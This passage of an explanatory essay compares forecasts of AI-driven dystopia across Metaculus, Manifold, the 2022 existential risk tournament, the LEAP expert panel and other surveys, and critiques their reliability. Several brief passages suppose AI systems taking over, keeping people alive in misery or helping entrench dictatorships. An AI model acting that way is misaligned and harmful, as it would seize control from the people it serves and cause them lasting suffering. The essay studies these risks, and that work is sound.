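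The Metaculus forecast has been much steadier. In July 2025, with 230 forecasters, AI-Dystopia had 48 percent of the combined probability of AI-Dystopia and Futurama. Its share was 47 percent in October and 44 percent in November. A single newcomer can't move a combined forecast very far, however much they care about the question. But a steady forecast isn't necessarily accurate, and people who answered in 2024 may not have updated their answers.

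The sites also combine opinions differently. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Metaculus gives more weight to people who have forecast well. On Manifold, influence depends on how much mana someone is willing to spend. Good forecasters should gradually accumulate more mana, but people can also buy it, or earn it by asking popular questions and reacting quickly to news.

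Some evidence suggests that Metaculus is more accurate than Manifold on short-range questions. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions that appeared on both sites. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.084 on Metaculus and 0.107 on Manifold. This is a reason to trust Metaculus a little more, but the questions weren't a random sample, and neither site has a record on questions that take decades to resolve.

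### Who decides whether it is a dystopia

Manifold's moderators, if the site still has any, will resolve the first market in 2150 according to their own opinions. The second market's creator promises to try to resolve it but calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. The creator also plans to use the market's own probabilities to guide the resolution, so traders have a reason to predict what other traders will believe, regardless of what is true.

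The judges might not be free to answer honestly. One commenter joked that if AI-Dystopia happens, the market "will be forced to resolve as singularia". A regime that controlled speech would probably prefer to be remembered as benevolent. A trader who expected this would pay less for AI-Dystopia shares and more for Singularia shares.

If the Manifold traders had the same beliefs about the future as the Metaculus forecasters, but expected the judges to record 70 percent of AI-Dystopias as Singularia, their prices would be about 31 percent for Futurama, 7 for AI-Dystopia and 36 for Singularia. The actual prices were 36, 9 and 38. The close match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that a low price for dystopia can mean either that traders think dystopia is unlikely or that they expect the judges to record it as something else.

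### Waiting until 2150

A prediction market works best when people who spot a wrong price can profit by correcting it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains why this incentive fails for distant events. Suppose a share that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks the outcome is 60 percent likely. The expected profit is 10 cents whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, the same 50 cents might earn more in the stock market, so the trader may not correct the price.

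The wait for the AI worlds is far longer. Someone certain of AI-Dystopia could buy shares at 9 and receive 100 in 2150, a return of about 2 percent a year. The shares would grow 11-fold by then, while the same mana at 5 percent interest would grow more than 400-fold.

The delay also distorts prices, pushing them towards 50 percent in the model developed in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012). Betting against an unlikely event ties up much more money than betting on it. Suppose a contract that pays 100 if the event happens is priced at 9. A buyer who believes the true chance is 13 percent pays 9 for an expected profit of 4, or 44 percent. A seller who believes it is 5 percent has to put up 91 for the same expected profit, or about 4 percent. Buyers therefore have a stronger incentive to trade, which pushes low prices up.

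Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this pattern in more than 500,000 real transactions. Prices were fairly well calibrated when an event was close, but when it was distant, they were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. The distortion may be smaller in Maresca's simulated markets with AI traders, where extending the wait from four days to two years added an error of only 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 5 to 11 in Page and Clemen's data. However, that wait is much shorter than 124 years.

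If this distortion affects Manifold, 9 percent is probably higher than the traders' own estimate. Correcting it would widen the gap with Metaculus, so the long wait doesn't explain why Manifold's figure is lower. Metaculus avoids the problem because its users don't stake anything, although they have less to lose by answering carelessly.

Markets can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest. In Maresca's simulations, this restored about 83 percent of the accuracy lost to the longer wait. According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), the site introduced 5 percent annual interest but soon removed it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. Manifold lends users mana, but some complained that borrowing limits still made long-term bets unattractive.

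Traders can also profit without waiting for the result. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Mantic Monday* that someone who bets on a warmer climate in 2121 can sell at a profit after ten warm years. This works only if evidence arrives gradually, as it might if AI kept destroying jobs or a few companies kept gaining power. A sudden coup might give no warning. Traders who plan to resell also have to predict how other people will react to the news. Alexander expects prediction markets to become much less reliable beyond a few decades.

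### Winning a bet in a ruined world

Because nobody can collect a payout if humanity goes extinct, a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* described such markets as "mana-weighted polls". *Manifold Markets isn't very good* adds that a few rich users keep the prices of some long-term AI extinction markets wherever they want, even though they are practically certain to lose mana.

For a dystopia, the effect on prices is smaller. Suppose a trader believes that AI-Dystopia has a 20 percent chance and that mana would be half as useful there as anywhere else. The price this trader considers fair is

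(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11 percent

so someone who took the price for a probability would underestimate the trader's belief by almost half. This effect does lower Manifold's figure relative to Metaculus's. It is probably weak in practice, because hardly anyone trading today can expect to spend their winnings in 2150 in any of the five worlds.

The thin trading and the judges seem to be the main reasons for the gap between the sites. Prices in the second market alone have implied a 20 to 63 percent chance of dystopia if one of the two middle worlds occurs. That range is wider than the gap between the sites, so the gap is weak evidence that their users disagree about the future.

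### Whether the five worlds are a partition

Aaronson and Barak modelled their list on five worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, but Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that the real future might be a mixture of several of their worlds or none of them, and that humanity could move from one to another. The forecasting sites nevertheless require the five probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

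Readers of the post found futures that didn't fit neatly into the five categories. The physicist John Preskill asked which category would cover people who merge with machines. Aaronson replied that such a future could count as Futurama, AI-Dystopia or Singularia, depending on how much someone would like being a cyborg. Another reader noted that of the two worlds with the largest changes, one is wonderful and the other terrible, and considered a huge change with mixed results much more likely than either.

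Some of the missing futures are dystopias. One reader imagined an automated police state that keeps running after its dictator dies without a successor. It benefits nobody, unlike Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia, which benefits an elite. The same reader suggested that powerful AI systems might keep people alive in misery, which is neither Singularia nor Paperclipalypse. If traders put these futures under Paperclipalypse because it seems closest, the AI-Dystopia figure underestimates the probability of technological dystopia. The figure is too high to the extent that it includes bad periods people could escape.

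If the outcome doesn't clearly fit one of the five worlds, the creator of the second Manifold market can choose the closest one or divide the payout between several. This lets the creator settle any outcome, but it makes the price harder to interpret. A price of 9 percent could mean a 9 percent chance of a clear AI-Dystopia, or an 18 percent chance of a world that the creator judges to be half AI-Dystopia and half Futurama.

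The boundary between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is the most troublesome because it depends on values. Suppose, using an invented split, that the 55 percent on Metaculus consists of 15 points for futures nearly everyone would call Futurama, 10 for futures nearly everyone would call AI-Dystopia, and 30 for futures people would disagree about. The conditional probability of dystopia is then 18 percent if an optimist classifies the disputed futures and 73 percent if a pessimist does.

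Politics would affect those judgements. Aaronson called AI-Dystopia the most "politically loaded" of the five worlds. He suspected that people who fear it usually think the wrong people already have too much power and that AI would give those people more. One reader described two opposite versions, one in which misinformation destroys trust in governments and science, and another in which governments use AI to censor and monitor everyone. Someone who fears only the first might welcome some of the censorship and monitoring in the second.

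The number of categories may also influence the answers. Someone with no idea what will happen might give each of the five worlds 20 percent, which makes dystopia 50 percent likely if one of the two middle worlds happens. In July 2025, every figure on Metaculus was within about 8 points of 20, so the forecast wasn't far from an even split. If Aaronson and Barak had listed the two political versions of AI-Dystopia separately, that person would have given dystopia two sixths of the total, and the conditional probability would have been 67 percent.

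### How people can use the forecasts

The computer scientist Daniel Paleka objected that the list isn't actionable. It sorts futures by outcome, and two nearly identical worlds might end very differently because of one person's decision. This is a good objection to treating the five worlds as separate paths that humanity might already be on. But the chance of each outcome can still matter to policy, because measures that prevent one disaster may encourage another.

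Aaronson and Barak recommend antitrust rules and open science to stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI. A reader replied that these measures would be catastrophic if self-improving AI is coming, because many rivals would race to build it and neglect safety. Aaronson agreed that different expectations about AI can justify opposite rules, and preferred to regulate slowly until people understood more.

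Suppose that greater openness would reduce the chance of AI-Dystopia by a fifth and increase the chance of Paperclipalypse by a fifth, and that the two are equally bad. Openness would then reduce the total risk by about 1.6 percentage points on the Metaculus figures from July 2025 (24.7 and 16.5 percent), but increase it by about 4 points on the second Manifold market's figures (9 and 30 percent). Anyone basing policy on these forecasts would first have to decide which one to believe, and neither is good enough to settle the matter.

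The Metaculus forecast is more useful for tracking changes in opinion. A large, lasting rise in AI-Dystopia's share would suggest that a fairly stable group of people had become more worried about who controls AI, even if the starting level was wrong. The Manifold prices are too erratic for this unless many more people trade.

Forecasters could learn more by asking about parts of AI-Dystopia that they can check within a few years, such as whether unemployment passes a certain level or whether a government replaces most of its soldiers with machines. Such questions need careful wording. Alexander describes a question on the Foresight Exchange, a prediction market founded in the 1990s, about whether the American government would collapse by 2025. The probability was still 20 percent in 2021, and he suspected the reason was that the rules counted a gold price of $2,500 an ounce as a sign of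 collapse. Gold passed that price in 2024 without the government collapsing.

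## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels from 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has recruited experts and superforecasters and asked them to explain their answers, whereas anyone can forecast on Metaculus or Manifold. Its first large project of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

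### The tournament of 2022

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's organisers wanted participants to make accurate forecasts and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. They next joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

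The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they paid people for predicting what other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring. If everyone expects the others to look hard for the right answer, the best way to predict their answers is to look for it too. The method fails when people expect others to be wrong. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent but expects everyone else to settle on 2 percent has an incentive to answer 2 percent.

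According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers asked about catastrophe, which kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, and extinction, which leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
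|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Subtracting 6 from 20 doesn't give the experts' chance of a technological dystopia, because neither kind of disaster is a dystopia. A world tyranny that took power without killing a tenth of humanity would not count as either, nor would an AI takeover that left billions of people alive in misery. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt free societies within a generation.

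Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to fill this gap in the tournament with related questions on Metaculus. He read them as implying that superintelligent AI is much more likely to produce a society that is bad to live in than to cause a giant catastrophe. He warned readers not to take this too seriously, because he had pieced it together from questions that didn't quite fit.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

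Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they will never be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation. Only their long-range forecasts were extreme, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

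Participants also gave more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by the time it came.

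About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Worry about existential risk is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38 to 1 percent, still only a third of the 3 percent that experts gave without that assumption. Most of the disagreement must have been about what AGI would do once it existed.

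The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. In a separate survey, 912 college graduates gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute later gave members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. Odds make people think of lotteries, and people rarely use percentages below 1.

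An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the wording, which seems likely. But even if the wording changed their answers by a factor of only 10, the effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to four AI achievements that happened. The first three are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

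| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, both groups did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58, where lower is better and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

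Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters had, and were less accurate there. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts may have been less wrong about AI only because they expected more change in general.

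Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and the no-change rule gets all of those right. But it would also give a technological dystopia a probability of zero every year until one arrived, so its good record is no reason to use it to estimate that probability.

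### Whether short-range skill carries over

The institute found that the correlations between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. With only 38 resolved questions, luck affects each person's score a good deal and could hide a modest correlation. For now, the accuracy scores don't help us decide whether to trust the estimate of 20 percent or the estimate of 9 percent.

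Superforecasters have proven their skill over months, not decades. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 looks about 95 times as far ahead as those 300-day forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a much larger study of about a million resolved questions. It found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The longest of those forecasts looked years ahead.

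The AI results justify giving more weight to the experts' view on the pace of AI. The four achievements share a cause, so it is safer to count them as one surprise than as four. The experts gave that surprise about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did (24.6/9.7), so for someone who began by trusting the two groups equally, the odds in favour of the experts' view should rise from 1:1 to 5:2. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters again underestimated progress most, and AI experts less, in the following period, the 18 months to October 2026. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But pace is the smaller part of the disagreement about extinction, and nobody has yet scored either group's forecasts of what powerful AI does to people.

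### A survey that included good futures

The tournament's main questions were about disasters. AI Impacts, a research project, asked a broader question in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which it ran in late 2023 and published in January 2024. This survey is the source of the 2047 date that 80,000 Hours gives for machines that outdo people at every task. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of such machines: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 percent.

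Unlike Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, these five grades cover every possible future without overlap, because any future can be graded by its value. But they are of limited use for estimating the probability of dystopia. A permanent tyranny could be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", depending on how harsh it was, and "extremely bad" also includes extinction.

The sample may also be skewed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention the criticism that researchers who ignored the invitation may have held different views from those who replied.

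### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they change their minds as AI improves. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey.

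The first report, by Murphy and colleagues, mistakenly said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of "slow" progress. The survey had asked a different question, which was what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. One expert might see a 23 percent chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel would call it rapid, and otherwise expect no one to. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23, although the second gives rapid progress no chance.

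A reader noticed the problem, and titotal explained it in detail. The institute then corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version describes the 23 percent as the expected share of the panel.

Wave 8 of the panel, in April and May 2026, included questions about whether AI will be good for people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to these questions.

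| Share who expect this over the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on the United States overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The percentages in this table are shares of people, not probabilities, so 57.5 percent doesn't mean that experts give a benign future a 57.5 percent chance. If every expert thought a good outcome 60 percent likely, all of them might answer "positive", and the share would be 100 percent.

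The combination of better problem-solving and worse relationships resembles a mild version of Forster's underground city, where people have thousands of acquaintances and hardly ever meet. Most experts still expect the overall effect to be good, so they presumably think better health, wealth or problem-solving will outweigh the harm to relationships.

### Risks and benefits if AI progresses rapidly

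In waves 9 and 10, held between May and July 2026, experts forecast disasters and benefits under different assumptions about AI progress. The slow-progress scenario assumes that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and the rapid-progress scenario assumes that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forecasts below are the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

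| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

A catastrophe again means that more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The extra 8 percentage points of risk by 2100 could therefore mean an expected loss of between 0.8 percent of humanity, if each catastrophe kills just over 10 percent of people, and 8 percent, if each one kills everybody. Weighing that loss against ten more years of life would be hard without knowing where it falls in this range. The figures also exclude bad futures in which few people die.

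The panel's question closest to dystopia is about authoritarian rule. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which grades countries on their democracy every year, classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5 percent chance that at least three will.

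If all eight countries were equally likely to become authoritarian, and did so independently, a 25 percent chance of two or more doing so would require about a 12 percent chance for each. The chance of three or more would then be 6 percent, very close to the panel's 5 percent. But the chance of at least one would be 64 percent, which seems high for a panel that expects little change when it makes no assumption about AI. The experts may instead be imagining a common cause, such as cheap automated surveillance, that makes several democracies authoritarian together in a minority of futures.

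An authoritarian Italy in 2040 would not be a technological dystopia. Caplan's estimate excludes ordinary dictatorships, many of which have ended. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance of losing some of the free countries that, in his account, helped bring totalitarianism down. A regime trying to entrench itself would then have fewer free countries to fear.

The experts didn't expect the gains in health and wealth to make people much happier. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 on average in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI progressed quickly or slowly. Some respondents expected the wealth to go to a minority, and some foresaw a "crisis in human purpose", much as Kaczynski did.

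This forecast offers little reassurance about dystopia. A median describes the middle of the range, so it could stay at 5.5 even if every forecaster saw a 20 percent chance of a collapse to 2. A rise wouldn't prove that things had gone well either, since people conditioned to be content, like the citizens of *Brave New World*, would probably rate their lives a 10.

### Why these forecasts do not show cause

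In the median expert's forecasts, a catastrophe caused by AI is five times as likely by 2100 under rapid progress as under slow progress. Some of that difference may come from other factors associated with the pace of progress, so slowing AI down would not necessarily remove four fifths of the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this ambiguity as a known flaw in conditional forecasts. For example, forecasters might think a stock market crash is more likely when the Democrats win an election because the victory would cause a crash, or because voters tend to choose the Democrats when the economy is already in trouble.

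The panel's figures could arise even if the speed of AI progress had no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that risk is 12 percent in a world where companies and states compete recklessly and 1 percent in a careful world, however fast AI improves. If 80 percent of the rapid-progress worlds are reckless, their average risk is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 1, or about 10 percent. If only 10 percent of the slow-progress worlds are reckless, their average risk is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1, or about 2 percent. In that case, a government that slowed AI without reducing the recklessness would not lower the risk.

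In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. That is plausible, so some of the fivefold difference is probably an effect of speed, but the forecasts can't show how much.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The figures for rapid progress matter more if rapid progress is likely, and the pace of progress has already surprised the panel. In August and September 2025, the organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median of 277 experts gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81 percent, and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

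In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof came about 14 months after the survey and more than 13 years before the deadline. If a 60 percent chance were spread evenly over the years to 2040, only about 5 percent would fall in those 14 months.

The 60 percent forecast did reasonably well, with a Brier score of 0.16. The experts who said less than 30 percent score above 0.49. One result is weak evidence about anyone's calibration, but it points in the same direction as the tournament's AI questions, as does another of the panel's forecasts. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra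 scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

Readers who think the panel underrates the speed of AI can adjust its estimates themselves. Without any assumption about progress, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Treat the panel's 23 and 28 percent as rough probabilities of rapid and slow progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. For the total to be 5 percent, the risk under moderate progress has to be about 4.4 percent:

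0.23 × 10 + 0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 4.4 ≈ 5

Someone who gives rapid progress a 60 percent chance, moderate progress 30 percent and slow progress 10 percent would then get about 7.5 percent. The sum is approximate, because medians don't have to average out exactly and the 23 and 28 percent are really shares of the panel. Still, it shows that a large change of mind about the speed of progress raises the total by only half.

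### Other panels, human and artificial

Experts can give very different answers when organisers define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. The researchers, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

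Their definition of catastrophe is much broader than LEAP's. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), it covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The last criterion brings it closer to dystopia than the tournament's questions were, although five years of damage to democracy, however severe, isn't lock-in. Centralisation of power was among five risks that stayed above 10 percent even when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions.

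The MIT figures are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance by 2050 to an event that is easier to bring about in most respects, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They placed a quarter of that chance, or about 16 percent, before 2031. Both panels could be right if the 18 risks nearly always struck together, or if most of the catastrophes damaged democracy or privacy without killing many people or costing much. It seems more likely that people overestimate the probability of each danger when they rate 24 of them one at a time.

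Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also collected forecasts from AI systems. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. At launch, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3 percent, more than twice the LEAP experts' 5 percent. For 2050, the median was 6 percent, and individual forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The institute also collects the models' forecasts of human disempowerment, an outcome closer to dystopia.

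AI systems matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, so their estimates deserve some attention. But the benchmark covers questions whose answers can be checked, and, as with human forecasters, the systems' short-range skill may not carry over to long-range questions. The models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about AI risk, so their estimates aren't an independent check on human ones. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

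### The case against using such numbers in policy

Kapoor and Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to those people, and that forecasters have only three ways to do so.

People usually estimate probabilities from past cases. Insurers can price a driver's risk because millions of similar people have driven before, but there are no past cases of AI driving a species like ours extinct. Even plentiful data may not tell us much about events far more extreme than those recorded. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear mathematical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in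 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because a slight bend in the curve would make it a thousand times smaller.

A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with their energy. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

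Narayanan and Kapoor describe estimates based on personal judgement as guesses. As evidence, they cite how widely answers varied in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 12 percent or more and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The forecasters' written reasons contained ordinary speculation rather than special knowledge.

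They argue that a good track record wouldn't make the guesses reliable, because scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If both forecast events of every likelihood, from impossible to certain, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better.

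This example proves less than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. It requires so many forecasts only because the two forecasters agree about nearly all the events. An organiser who asked only about very rare events would need a few hundred forecasts. If a forecaster correctly gave each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance, the probability that none would happen is only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). An organiser could therefore, in principle, detect forecasters who exaggerate small risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to doubt that someone who is careful about rare earthquakes will also be careful about AI.

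They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may report a higher number to avoid that penalty. The argument about who takes part is convincing, but the one about scoring is weaker, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 10 percent should report about 5 percent anyway.

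In 2024 they wrote that anyone who uses the tournament's figures at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The accuracy study a year later weakened this advice, finding that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that the superforecasters were less accurate on AI.

### Decisions without a probability

The most common reply is that governments have to act as if they had a probability, even if they don't write one down. Suppose a safety rule would cost society 1 unit and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2 percent. A minister who rejects the rule because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.2 percent, and that assumption also needs to be justified.

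One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a similar point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could be so sure if nobody can estimate the risk. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader replied that the policies should also work if the risk is high. Both objections seem right. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first only by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, as Nordmann did with those who feared mind-reading machines.

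The argument about legitimacy is harder to answer because it applies whatever the size of the risk. A minister might be right to believe privately in a 5 percent risk and still be unable to justify the rule to a company it would put out of business. A guess seems good enough for deciding what to study or which dangers to watch, but it is a poor basis for forcing people to make large sacrifices unless a range of reasonable guesses leads to the same decision.

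Narayanan and Kapoor favour AI forecasts about milestones and economic effects, where a track record is informative, and Narayanan later co-authored LEAP's first report. Much of the route to a technological dystopia consists of events that can be forecast in this way. Democracies have become dictatorships often enough to provide a base rate, the Economist Intelligence Unit will continue to grade countries every year, and the panel's question about the ten largest economies resolves in 2040. Forecasts of extinction have no similar evidence to draw on. But the last step towards dystopia, in which AI makes a dictatorship impossible to remove, also has no past cases, and none of the panels has estimated its probability.

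## William MacAskill's case for weighing futures by value as well as likelihood

Even if a panel estimated the chance of a permanent dictatorship, governments would still need to know how bad it would be and how good the alternatives are before deciding how hard to work on preventing it. In August 2025, Forethought published "Better Futures", a series of essays in which the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues weigh possible futures by their value as well as their likelihood. They conclude that humanity may have much more to gain from improving the futures in which it survives than from making survival more likely.

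### Survival multiplied by value

The series measures every long-run future on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. "Best feasible" means so good that only one possible future in 10,000 would be better. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) then approximates the expected value of the future as

S × F

where S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future worth almost nothing, and F is the expected value of the future if it does.

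MacAskill (2025) illustrates this in *Introducing Better Futures* with an 80 percent chance of survival and futures that achieve 10 percent of the possible value. He says these figures are close to his own view.

| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
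| Every surviving future becomes the best feasible one | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Both | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

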